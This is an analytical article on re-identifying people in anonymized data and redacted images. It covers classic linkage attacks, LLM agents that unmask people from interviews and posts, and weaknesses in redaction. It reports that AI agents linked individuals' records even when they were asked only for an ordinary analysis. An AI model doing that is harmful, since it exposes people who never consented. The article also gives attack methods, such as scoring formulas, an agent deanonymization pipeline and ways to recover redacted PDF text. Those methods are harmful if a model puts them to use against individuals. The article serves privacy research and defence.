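Rocher and colleagues concluded that 15 demographic details would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly in any dataset. Even a small sample therefore gives little protection to someone whose details are unique in the population. An attacker still needs a source that links all 15 details to a name, and both sources must have recorded them in the same way.

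### Hospital stays, searches and film ratings

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees released their hospital records without names. The governor assured the public that this protected patients' privacy. Sweeney, then a student, knew that the governor lived in Cambridge and bought the city's voter list for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, postcode, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Six people on the list had the governor's birth date. Three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his postcode, so Sweeney could use his birth date, sex and postcode to pick out his hospital record.

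This attack linked hospital data to a voter list that contained names, using exact postcode, birth date and sex. The voter list alone couldn't prove the match, because tens of thousands of residents were missing from it, and one of them could have been a man with the same postcode and birth date. News coverage of the governor's collapse at a public event provided an independent check, but most patients have no such coverage.

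In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users. It replaced each username with a number, which kept each user's searches together. Reporters at the *New York Times* identified one user from her searches about places and family. The data had no columns to match against a voter list, so they had to read the searches for details she had typed about her own life. They then asked the woman, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Few attackers would want to check a match that way.

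Netflix also published data in 2006, about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, as part of a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov attacked it in *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset*. They assumed an attacker who knows roughly how someone rated a few films and roughly when, perhaps from a conversation at work. The attacker gives every Netflix record the score

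*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ · (e^(−|*r*ᵢ − *r*′ᵢ| / 1.5) + e^(−|*d*ᵢ − *d*′ᵢ| / 30)).

The sum covers the films the attacker knows about that also appear in the record. For each film, *r*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the rating and date the attacker has, and *r*′ᵢ and *d*′ᵢ are those in the record. A wrong rating or date lowers the score without ruling the record out. For example, a date off by 30 days reduces the date part of the film's score to 37% of its maximum.

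The weight *w*ᵢ is 1 / log *n*ᵢ, where *n*ᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film that 100 people rated therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. The attacker accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second highest by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Narayanan and Shmatikov called this lead the eccentricity. The attacker therefore gives no answer when two records fit about equally well, as they might for somebody who has seen only popular films.

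Eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, were enough to single out 99% of records in the Netflix data when the rating dates were accurate to within 14 days. To find names, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website. They found two subscribers whose records scored at least 15 standard deviations above the next-best match. Neither Netflix nor the two people confirmed the matches, so the only evidence for them was the gap in scores. The linked records included films that the two had not reviewed publicly, and Narayanan and Shmatikov considered some of the information these films revealed to be sensitive.

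### Rebuilding the census

Publishing summary statistics instead of individual records doesn't always prevent linkage, because enough statistics can determine the records. Suppose published tables show that a city block has three residents with an average age of 40, a median age of 30 and a maximum age of 80. Their ages add up to 120, so the youngest must be 10.

The US Census Bureau did this with its own tables from the 2010 census. It rebuilt a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 309 million people, then compared the rebuilt records with the confidential answers. They matched exactly in 46% of cases, and in 71% if age could be off by a year. The Bureau then linked the rebuilt records to commercial databases that contain names and addresses. This attached names to 138 million records, and the names were correct for 52 million of them, or 17% of the population.

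The population researchers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2021 that the Bureau had not compared its results with chance and that random guessing would produce most of the matches. For example, in a block of 100 people, with 80 possible ages and two sexes, a record with a randomly chosen age and sex has a 47% chance of matching at least one resident.

Census Bureau researchers and colleagues replied in 2023 with *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. They showed that the tables allow only one possible set of records for 70% of blocks, which hold 97 million people. An attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million residents of those blocks who were unique in their block by age and sex and did not belong to its largest racial and ethnic group. Guessing the largest group would be wrong for all of them, so chance can't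 explain the result.

The 2023 result is good evidence that the tables revealed individual answers, but the figure of 52 million names overstates what an outsider could do. The attack had overlapping data and a named source, but 86 million of its 138 million names were wrong. An outsider could not have checked most of the matches without the confidential answers, which only the Bureau had.

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau added noise to its tables under a form of differential privacy, but the tables still allow inference of race and ethnicity. For 98% of respondents, guessing that they belong to the largest racial and ethnic group in their block is right 75% of the time on average. The guess relies on what the neighbours reported, so a person's own answer hardly affects it.

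### What language models changed

Each of the older attacks required someone to read thousands of searches or write a scoring rule for one dataset. A language model can extract quasi-identifiers from text, search for people who fit them, and compare the candidates, following instructions in plain English. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Netflix data in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave AI agents that could open files and run code the records of 1,000 subscribers and a few ratings from one of them. The ratings could be off by one star and the dates by up to 21 days. The table gives the percentage of subscribers each method identified.

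| Ratings known | Narayanan and Shmatikov's method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| 4 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 53.3 |

With four or more ratings, the agents did about as well as the purpose-built method. With two ratings, GPT-5 was clearly better because it kept using weak evidence, such as close dates, when several records fitted. Ko and colleagues emphasize a larger gap, between 79.2% and 56.0%, but the 56.0% comes from a version of the purpose-built method that tolerated date errors of only 14 days. The test was also easier than the original problem, because it used 1,000 records instead of 480,000 and the right one was always among them.

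The researchers also repeated the AOL attack. They removed histories in which users had searched for their own names, and picked 40 that contained repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access did the reading and searching that reporters had done in the original attack. It proposed names, and the researchers confirmed ten of them against public evidence. This success rate is not typical, because the 40 histories were unusually rich in clues.

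### Identification nobody asked for

An agent may also identify people when the user only wants an ordinary analysis. Ko and colleagues made 60 pairs of ten-record tables, with exactly one person appearing in both tables of each pair. In one example, the first table listed a shop's customers and the second contained anonymous product reviews. In some requests, the researchers asked the agent whether people who write reviews spend more. In others, they asked it to find anyone in both tables, or to find one particular customer among the anonymous reviewers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent linked the right pair of records.

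| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40 | 13 | 77 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48 | 85 | 92 |
| Find a particular customer | 72 | 85 | 98 |

The ordinary questions required information from both tables, so matching rows was a natural way to answer them. It wasn't always necessary, since GPT-5 completed most of the analyses and seldom linked anyone. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's unrequested linking from 77% to 7%, with a small loss of usefulness. The tables were deliberately simple, with no similar records that the agent could mistake for a match. A company's real files would make linking harder, but they may also have many people in common.

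This kind of linkage removes a safeguard that depended on people's intentions. An analyst who keeps a promise not to re-identify anyone can still receive a report that re-identifies people. The company already has a customer table with names, so the agent needs no web search.

### Four stages

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack on free text into four stages. First, a language model extracts details such as occupation, city and interests from a person's posts and summarizes them. Second, software computes an embedding of each summary and searches for the candidates with the closest embeddings. Third, a stronger model reasons about the shortlist and picks the best match or none. Finally, the attacker calibrates the results by ranking the matches by confidence and discarding those below a threshold.

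The choice of threshold is a trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people the attacker finds. An attacker who answers only when nearly certain has high precision and low recall.

Lermen and colleagues tested attacks in three settings. In the first, an agent with web access tried to find the real names behind the anonymized profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, but the researchers deleted the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

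In the second setting, the attacker starts with a named person and looks for their pseudonymous account. The researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. In the third, the attacker matches two pseudonymous accounts of the same person. To simulate this, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments in two, either by film forum or by date with a one-year gap. They compared their method with versions of the Netflix attack adapted to each task. The table gives recall at 99% precision.

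| Task | Candidates | Adapted Netflix attack (%) | Language models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 0.1 | 45.1 |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Reddit, a year apart | 10,000 | about 0 | about 33 |

The reasoning stage contributed most of the gain in the first task, since embeddings alone reached a recall of only 4.4%. The older method's failure is understandable because it needs many matching ratings or other structured details, and for almost half of the film forum users, only one film appeared in both halves of their comments. The language models also did poorly on these users, finding 3.1% of them at 90% precision, compared with 48.1% of users with ten or more films in common.

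More candidates made the search harder, but not by much. When the number of Hacker News accounts rose from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2%. These tests were all closed-world, so the right account was always there to find. Lermen and colleagues also worked out what happens when it often isn't. If a share *π* of the people have a matching account, then

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

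where *T* is the share of those people whom the attacker matches correctly, *M* is the share whom the attacker matches wrongly, and *F* is the share of people without an account whom the attacker matches to somebody anyway.

They report that, at 90% precision, the attack would find 9% of the people with an account even if only one person in 10,000 had one. By the formula, with *π* = 0.0001 and *T* = 0.09, this requires *F* to be at most about one in a million. The test included only about 5,000 people without a match, too few to measure such a low rate.

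Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page were not trying to hide. They argue that precision should hold up better, since an attacker who is good at abstaining will also abstain on more careful users. This argument is more plausible for people who reveal little than for those who deliberately leave false clues.

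### Interviews with scientists

A test on people whom a publisher had promised some privacy gives better evidence of what these agents can do in practice. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 AI-conducted interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing names and other identifiers. The interviewees included 125 scientists, and Tianshi Li of Northeastern University soon matched six of them to published papers.

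Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had described earlier research. It proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers checked the names by hand, found that two contradicted the interviews, and judged the other nine to be right. By this count, at least nine of the 125 scientists, or 7%, were identifiable, but the researchers had no list of the true names and could not be certain of these nine.

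Scientists' interviews suit this attack because their papers are public, carry their names, and describe the same work in similar words. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other occupations. A first search produced names for 72 interviewees. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times for each and accepted a name only if it came up at least three times. This left 43 names, or 3.4% of the interviews, including one found by a different route. Repeating the search removes names that come up by chance, but an agent can also make the same mistake every time.

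To measure accuracy, Wen and Li needed interviews whose subjects they could already identify. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public questions, and had a language model write an interview for each based on the person's public web pages. They then removed direct identifiers. Readers who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

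The best five of 15 model configurations named 47% to 48% of the subjects. Two of the five used open-weight models, which people can run without a provider's safeguards. Agents found professors most easily, because universities and journals publish a lot about them. Averaged over the configurations, agents confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their films with many other cast members. All the subjects had sought some publicity, so the rates would be lower for the general public.

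In six of the configurations, 89% to 97% of the names that agents marked as highly confident were correct. An attacker can therefore get a fairly reliable list from these names without checking each one. When agents saw the right name in their search results but didn't choose it, they usually named a specific wrong person rather than giving a vague answer.

Masking more names did not prevent most re-identifications. Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one agent had already identified, and used standard software to mask every person, place and organization name it recognized. At least one agent still identified 85.3% of them. A role, a project and a time period can be enough to identify someone, and software that looks for names leaves most of these details in place.

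Telling the agents to protect privacy lowered their average accuracy on the same interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent then named nobody, the right name had already appeared in its search results, so anyone who can read the agent's search history can recover the name.

### A name from one text

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without searching. In the test by Wen and Li, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the subjects from memory alone. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or other samples of the person's writing.

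One set of texts consisted of 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models could not have memorized the answers. One researcher, who had helped run the conference, did all the tests on these reviews so that the others never saw them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so 48.8% of the time.

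An attacker can do better with a list of possible authors. The conference had published the names of most of its reviewers, and giving Fable that list raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible score was 84.1%, because some reviewers had asked to be left off the list.

This attack links anonymous text to named writing in the model's training data, so people who have published little under their own names are much harder to identify. In a separate test, Desai and colleagues asked Fable to rate its familiarity with each reviewer. It had identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and for none of those by people it rated as unknown. Fable also matched 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments to the right username. The match rate was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year and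 2% for those with none.

Models seem to recognize authors by topic as well as by style. In a test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 received five keywords about each paper and had to name two researchers who work on the topic. One of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Given the full text and asked to name the author, the model was right 76% of the time.

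The attacker can use the model's reported confidence to judge whether an answer is likely to be right. On the public texts, Fable was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%, which it did for a quarter of its answers. A right answer for a review is a real name, but for a Reddit comment it is only a username, which the attacker still has to link to a person. The username does lead to all the user's other posts, which give an agent far more quasi-identifiers to search with than the single comment did.

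## What a measured success rate says about real risk

Revelio, the system that restores blurred faces and searches for them in a gallery, named the right person for 95.9% of heavily blurred portraits. That doesn't mean a marcher whose blurred face appeared in a newspaper has a 95.9% chance of exposure. For the test result to put her in danger, four things must be true:

1. The attack works on pictures like hers.
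2. She is in the attacker's gallery.
3. The attacker can tell right answers from wrong ones.
4. Someone wants to know who she is and tries to find out.

The evidence is usually strongest for the claim that attacks work, although most tests, including Revelio's, use better pictures than an attacker would have. Success on easy pictures still proves that the protection can fail, but a failed attack shows only that the attacker tested was too weak.

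### Faces that are not in the gallery

Revelio flags a photograph as showing someone absent from the gallery if none of its 50 restored faces is close enough to any picture there. Zhai and colleagues tested this on 97 heavily blurred photographs of 91 people who had no pictures in the gallery. With the distance limit they chose, Revelio flagged 92% of these photographs. It also wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs of people who were in the gallery.

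Suppose an attacker runs 10,000 blurred faces from protests through Revelio, and 1% of them belong to people in the gallery. Of those 100 faces, 88 pass the limit, and Revelio names 95.9% of the 88 correctly, or about 84. But 8% of the 9,900 faces not in the gallery also pass, and Revelio gives each of these 792 somebody else's name. The table compares this with a case in which half the faces are in the gallery.

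| Result | 1% in the gallery | 50% in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| In the gallery, right name | 84 | 4,220 |
| In the gallery, wrong name | 4 | 180 |
| Not in the gallery, named anyway | 792 | 400 |
| Share of accepted names that are right | 9.6% | 88% |

The calculation assumes that the distance limit and the vote on the name make mistakes independently, so that the 95.9% also holds for faces that pass the limit. This assumption has little effect, because the number of right names in the first case must be between 84 and 88 even if the mistakes are related. The 8% is a much larger source of uncertainty, because it comes from only about eight photographs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, which would mean about 400 to 1,500 wrongly named strangers.

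An attacker who expected few matches would set a stricter limit. For nine out of ten names to be right when 1% of the faces are in the gallery, the system could wrongly name no more than about six of the 9,900 absent people, even if the stricter limit removed no correct names. A test on 97 photographs can't show whether Revelio could achieve that.

Being absent from the gallery doesn't fully protect the marcher either, because Revelio still restores her face. Its portraits of absent people were an average distance of 0.86 from the true face when it flagged the person as absent and 0.78 when it did not. These are not much worse than the 0.71 for people in the gallery before extra training. Zhai and colleagues point out that an attacker could publish the portrait and wait for a friend, relative or colleague to recognize it, much as Interpol did with the unswirled picture in 2007. They did not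 test how often acquaintances would recognize the person.

### Attackers with a short list

The share of faces in the gallery depends on who is searching. Suppose a company has portraits of its 800 employees and wants to know which of them joined the protests. If each person in a gallery is equally likely to resemble a stranger, the company's gallery would produce a false match for about 1.1% of strangers, compared with 8% for Revelio's gallery of 6,084 people.

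If the other rates stayed the same, about 43% of the accepted names would be right if 1% of the 10,000 faces belonged to employees, and about 95% if half of them did. The company could then check who had taken that day off. These percentages are estimates, not test results. The restoration model would need other people's faces to train on.

Narayanan and Felten (2014) argue in *No silver bullet* that discussions of re-identification often leave out attackers such as a spouse, a nosy neighbour, a political rival or an investigator, who usually want to find one person and already know a lot about them. The average success rate over a whole release can therefore be very low while the risk to a few people in it is high.

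### The case for de-identification

De-identification is the usual American term for removing or coarsening identifying details before sharing data. Defenders of the practice rely heavily on *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011), which screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had re-identified people. On average, the attacks re-identified 26% of records, and the six attacks on health data averaged 34%.

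However, most of the attacked data had little protection, and only two of the 14 datasets met an existing standard for de-identification. One contained health data prepared under Safe Harbor, a rule in the US health privacy law HIPAA that requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most small geographic areas. The attackers re-identified two of the 15,000 people in that dataset, or 0.013%.

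In 2014, Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of ITIF published a white paper arguing that de-identification works. According to ITIF's summary (2014), they argue that commentators exaggerate what the research shows and that a new attack is a reason to improve the methods rather than abandon them.

*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) re-examines the attack on the Massachusetts governor's hospital record. The voter list used in the attack covered only about 55% of the people in Cambridge, so Barth-Jones calculated how likely it was that no other man shared the governor's details. According to 2000 census figures, 174 men aged 50 lived in his postcode. The chance that none of the other 173 had his birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%. Barth-Jones concludes that the identification was certain only because news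 reports had described the governor's hospital stay.

The 62% estimate is too low for an attacker who has the voter list, because the list shows that no other registered man shared the governor's birthday. About 35% of the city's voting-age residents were missing from the list. If the same share of the men counted in the estimate were missing, about 61 of them could have shared his birthday unnoticed, and the chance that none did is about 85%. The remaining 15% is enough doubt for Barth-Jones's main point to hold.

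Barth-Jones (2015) also criticizes researchers for treating uniqueness as if it were re-identification and for not specifying everything an attacker would need. IAPP quotes Barth-Jones comparing de-identification with door locks and seatbelts, which people value even though they don't protect them completely.

Newer work supports parts of this case. Jwa and colleagues estimated that an attacker who did not try to fill in the missing face would match only 0.03% to 0.8% of defaced brain scans when searching a realistic population. The review *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* found no published attack method for data that is kept under strict access controls and cannot be linked to other sources. This finding is good evidence for controlled access, but it is little evidence about the risk to data that anyone can download.

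### What the critics answer

Cavoukian and Castro wrote that the attack on Netflix's film ratings had re-identified only two of 480,189 subscribers, or 0.0004%. Narayanan and Felten object that the attack, which Narayanan carried out with Shmatikov, was a proof of concept. They argue that if someone shows on video how to defeat a car's security system, it is no comfort that only one car in a million has been broken into.

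El Emam and Arbuckle replied two weeks later, in *De-Identification*, that re-identification is a matter of probability, so one success doesn't show that every record is vulnerable. They are right, but the 0.0004% is not a success rate, because the attackers had looked for only a few dozen people. El Emam's own review lists the result as two of 50, or 4%, nearly 10,000 times higher. Neither figure measures how many subscribers a determined attacker could name.

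The two sides also disagreed about a dataset that El Emam's team had de-identified for the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict patients' future health from their insurance claims. The team estimated a 0.84% probability of re-identifying a patient. Before the release, the organizers asked Narayanan to attack the data, and he calculated that up to 12.5% of patients were vulnerable.

The estimates differ because the researchers assumed different attackers. El Emam's team assumed an attacker who doesn't know the order of a patient's claims, such as whether a heart attack came before a broken arm. Narayanan assumed an attacker who knows the year of each visit. According to El Emam and Arbuckle, the 12.5% estimate also depends on the attacker knowing seven of the patient's diagnosis codes. A quarter of patients had at least seven, and about half of those were unique.

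El Emam and Arbuckle consider this unrealistic, since most patients don't know many of their own codes. They add that Narayanan's attack did not identify anyone by name, and that their own attempt to match the data with Californian hospital records produced very few matches. A neighbour would rarely know seven of a patient's diagnoses, but a former insurer could easily have them on file. El Emam and Arbuckle reply that someone who knows so much would learn little more, but an insurer with one year's claims could still learn what happened to the patient the following year.

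Estimates of re-identification risk can show a hospital that publishing a year of birth is much safer than publishing the full date, even if the absolute figures are unreliable. Narayanan and Felten call all such estimates meaningless because nobody knows what other data an attacker has, but this is too strong. Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016), in *Anonymization and Risk*, take a middle position, arguing that perfect anonymization has failed but that protecting the people in shared data remains essential.

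The 2011 review is also weaker support than its defenders suggest. El Emam and colleagues themselves concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge how well de-identification works. The 95% confidence interval for the average success rate was 5% to 48%, and the 0.013% figure comes from a single study. Their literature search ended in October 2010, long before language models could search the web for people who fit a description.

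They also reviewed no attacks on medical images. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* proposes a newer method for rating risk from published attacks, but it excludes images as too complex. The low rates for properly de-identified tables therefore don't show that a patient whose X-ray is public faces a low risk.

The researchers on both sides have a stake in the answer. Narayanan built his reputation partly on attacks like the one on Netflix. In the 2015 notice *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four researchers consult on de-identification.

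### Whether anyone would try

El Emam and colleagues treat the overall risk as a product:

P(re-identified) = P(someone tries) × P(success, if someone tries).

In a published attack, the probability of an attempt is always 1. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in the review, mostly to demonstrate a risk rather than exploit it. El Emam and colleagues add that poor odds of success should deter attackers, so good protection lowers both the probability of an attempt and the probability that it succeeds.

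Published attacks are a poor guide to how often people try to re-identify data. In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) explain that journals seldom publish a repeat of a known attack and that people with bad intentions don't report theirs. Some attacks need little skill. In a class project, undergraduates re-identified 35% of the victims in a Chicago homicide dataset by comparing it with a public register of deaths.

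El Emam and colleagues accept that successful attacks can go unreported, and repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find patients in a cancer registry who had outstanding loans. But they point out that unsuccessful attacks also go unpublished, which would make the 26% average success rate too high. They calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would significantly lower the average, while 65 with a 30% success rate would significantly raise it.

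A low success rate deters attackers less when each attempt costs little. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested costs only a few dollars per person, so an attacker can afford many failures. When an agent links records without being asked, re-identification can happen without anyone intending it.

### People named by mistake

A false match also harms someone, because an attacker who accepts it attaches the patient's diagnosis to another person's name. Barth-Jones counts errors in an attacker's data as protection, and they often do protect the patient, but not the person wrongly named. In the example with 1% of faces in the gallery, about 796 of the 880 accepted names are wrong, and each wrong name belongs to someone the attacker now believes was at a protest.

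These false matches can be convincing. Zhai and colleagues found that Revelio failed to flag people missing from the gallery mainly when it contained someone who looked like them. A person comparing the restored portrait with the gallery photograph would probably accept the match. The public may need even less evidence, as when people wrongly blamed two men for the Minneapolis shooting.

Text attacks make similar mistakes. In a test on 25 Reddit users who posted about academic life, Lermen and colleagues' agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly. A university that used such a list to punish critics would accuse five innocent people among the 18 named.

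A low success rate doesn't mean a low risk of harm. A careful investigator would probably discard the results of an attack that is right 10% of the time. If a careless employer or an angry crowd acted on them, the harm would fall mostly on people who were never in the release. Measuring only the risk to the people pictured misses that harm.

### A release that nobody can recall

A publisher can't fix a re-identifiable dataset after release the way a software company can patch a security flaw. Narayanan and colleagues point out that people who already hold the data have no reason to replace it with a less revealing version, and the publisher can't make them.

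In response to a public records request, New York City released logs of about 173 million taxi trips. The city had disguised each driver's and cab's licence number with a hash function, which turns an input into a code that is hard to reverse. But so few licence numbers were possible that anyone could compute the code for each one and look up the match, just as attackers do with pixelated digits. This revealed which driver had made each trip and made it possible to work out drivers' incomes.

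El Emam and Arbuckle blame poor practice, because the city had not mixed a secret random value into the codes. Doing so would have protected the drivers better, but not the passengers. Someone who saw a person get into a taxi could still use the time and place to find where the ride ended. The city could do nothing about either problem once people had downloaded the logs.

An anonymized release must withstand future attackers as well as present ones. If the chance of a successful attack were 2% a year, the chance of at least one success in 20 years would be about 33%, and the yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant. A heavy blur that looked safe before Revelio may no longer protect the face, and anyone who kept a copy of the picture can try the newer attack on it.

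New data can also make old releases easier to attack. In 2014, the US government published details of payments to named doctors under Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. Narayanan and colleagues warn that someone could combine such data with online reviews of doctors to identify patients in a dataset like the Heritage Health Prize's.

Attackers' information also goes out of date, because people move house and their faces age. El Emam and colleagues note that old background information can produce matches that look right but are wrong. This aging protects people less when the attacker has data from the same period as the release, such as photographs that the marcher's friends posted that year. It hardly protects them when the match relies on something stable, such as a date of birth or the shape of a patient's ribs.

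## Which redaction methods remain robust

A redaction is robust if even an attacker with unlimited computing power and every other photograph in the world would learn nothing about the person from the altered region. Publishers can use this thought experiment in place of a test against software that nobody has written yet.

Blurring a face does not prevent re-identification. In principle, an attacker could work out how every living person's face would look in any pose and light, blur the results, and keep those that match the published picture. No real computer could finish that search, but a neural network trained on blurred faces gets some of the same benefit with far less computation. A solid black box remains robust because every face looks the same under it.

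### Why no model can learn a face from a black box

Let *x* be the hidden face, *y* the region that the publisher released in its place, and *z* everything else the attacker has, including the rest of the picture. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives

P(*x* | *y*, *z*) = P(*x* | *z*) · P(*y* | *x*, *z*) / P(*y* | *z*).

The fraction measures how much better the released region fits this face than it fits faces in general. If the region would look the same whatever face was there, the fraction is 1, and

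P(*x* | *y*, *z*) = P(*x* | *z*).

The attacker then knows exactly as much after seeing the region as before.

Suppose an attacker knows that a marcher in a photo is one of 2,000 equally likely people, so each has a probability of 0.05%. If an editor has pixelated her face, and the blocks are 500 times as likely to come from one person's face as from anyone else's, that person's probability rises to 500 / (500 + 1,999), or 20%. A black box looks the same over any face, so everyone stays at 0.05%, however good the attacker's network is. A generative model can still draw a face in the box, but the box gives it no information about the real one.

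A redaction box can be any colour, as long as the colour doesn't depend on the face it covers. A box filled with the face's average colour reveals something about skin tone.

The argument covers only the region under the box. It does not limit P(*x* | *z*), which may already be close to 1 if the marcher's coat, walk or caption identifies her. It also holds only if the original values are gone from the file, nothing else in the release depends on them, and no other copy exists. Real redactions have failed to meet each of these conditions.

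### Original values left in the file

In December 2025, the US Justice Department released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Washington Times (2025) reported that social media users were recovering blacked-out text by copying and pasting it. The text came from a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate and included an allegation about payments to witnesses. Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* describes successfully doing the same and reports that the number of affected documents was unknown.

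A PDF stores text as characters with positions, and a drawn box is a separate object on top of them. According to the Examiner, officials drew boxes instead of using Adobe Acrobat's redaction tool, which deletes the text. That is plausible, but the document was an exhibit from an earlier lawsuit, so someone else may have drawn them.

Leaving the text in place under a redaction box is a common mistake. Bland and colleagues tested 11 PDF redaction tools and found that two of them did this. They also found more than 6,000 such redactions in public documents.

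Photographs redacted with a black marker tool can have a similar fault. At 95% opacity, the marker looks solid on most screens, but it only multiplies each pixel's value by 0.05. Values from 0 to 255 become values from 0 to 13, which leaves 14 possible shades. On a grey portrait of 224 × 224 pixels, these shades can carry about 190,000 bits, over a hundred times as much as the same portrait pixelated into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels.

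A redaction box also leaves the original pixel values intact in any area it misses. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) describes software for smart glasses designed to cover every bystander with a grey rectangle before the video leaves the glasses. The software failed to find about one in eight of all visible people, including small figures in the background. For the people the test clips were meant to show, the rectangles covered 98.5% of body pixels overall, but only 87.8% when the wearer turned their head quickly.

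### Surroundings that depend on what the box hides

Deleting a name from a PDF usually leaves a gap of the same width. In 12-point Times New Roman, "Smith" is 0.7 millimetres wider than "Jones", going by the letter widths that Bland and colleagues list. An attacker with a list of candidates can rule out every name that doesn't fit the gap, but some words, such as "martian", "templar" and "mineral", have exactly the same width.

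A PDF saved from Microsoft Word can reveal more about a redacted name than its width. When Word saves a PDF, it slightly adjusts the positions of letters, and these adjustments depend on the letters earlier in the line. If someone redacts the PDF afterwards, the letters to the right of the gap keep the adjustments that Word computed from the deleted name.

Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information about a deleted surname, enough to pick one employee out of 8,000. For a first name and surname from a voter register, the leak can reach 15.9 of the 19.6 bits needed to identify the name, and an attacker would guess it correctly 38% of the time. Converting the page to an image before redacting it hides the smallest shifts in letter position but preserves the width of the gap where the name was. Replacing the name with a fixed-length placeholder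 before making the PDF removes both clues.

A rectangle over a person can reveal their identity through its size and movement, since a tall person gets a tall box. Umair and colleagues tested this on 103 clips of 20 people. A gait recognizer given only the rectangles was right 10.86% of the time, compared with 11.12% for guessing. This result is the basis for the abstract's claim that matching is no better than chance. But a simpler method that compares average outlines scored 17.42%, against a chance level of 11.10%. The difference is only six or seven clips, so some of it may be luck.

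Neither attacker had trained on rectangles, and an attacker that had might do better. A publisher could avoid the problem by covering a whole group with one large rectangle that never moves.

### Copies of the original

A cropped JPEG can still contain a small preview of the uncropped picture, because cameras often store previews inside the file and editing software may not update them after a crop.

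In 2023, security researchers found a related fault in the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones. The editor wrote the cropped picture over the start of the original file without deleting the rest, so people could often recover part of what a user had cropped out. Google fixed the editor, but the fix did not protect screenshots people had already shared.

Unredacted copies of the image may remain on the photographer's phone, in a cloud backup or in another bystander's camera. A black box does not protect against someone who obtains one of them.

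MIRAGE encrypts and stores the original picture of each bystander so that the glasses' owner can restore it later if the bystander agrees. A trusted third party controls the keys. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys, but a real attacker trying a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years. Requiring a redaction method to withstand unlimited computing power therefore rules out some protections that are safe in practice.

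Theft or misuse of the keys is the more realistic danger. MIRAGE also encrypts these keys with RSA, an older method that a large quantum computer could break if anyone builds one.

### More layers of blur

anlen and Ivens asked experts how robust blurring is, and all of them answered that nobody can guarantee that a blur applied today will hold tomorrow. Their most consistent advice was to cover faces, bodies, tattoos, licence plates and buildings with solid blocks. anlen and Ivens worry that this could strip human rights photographs of their humanity, since even a blurred face gives a person some presence.

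The experts also suggested combining several methods: shrinking the picture, compressing it heavily, adding noise, and extending the blur to the hair, neck and shoulders. They considered combining methods more important than the strength of any one method.

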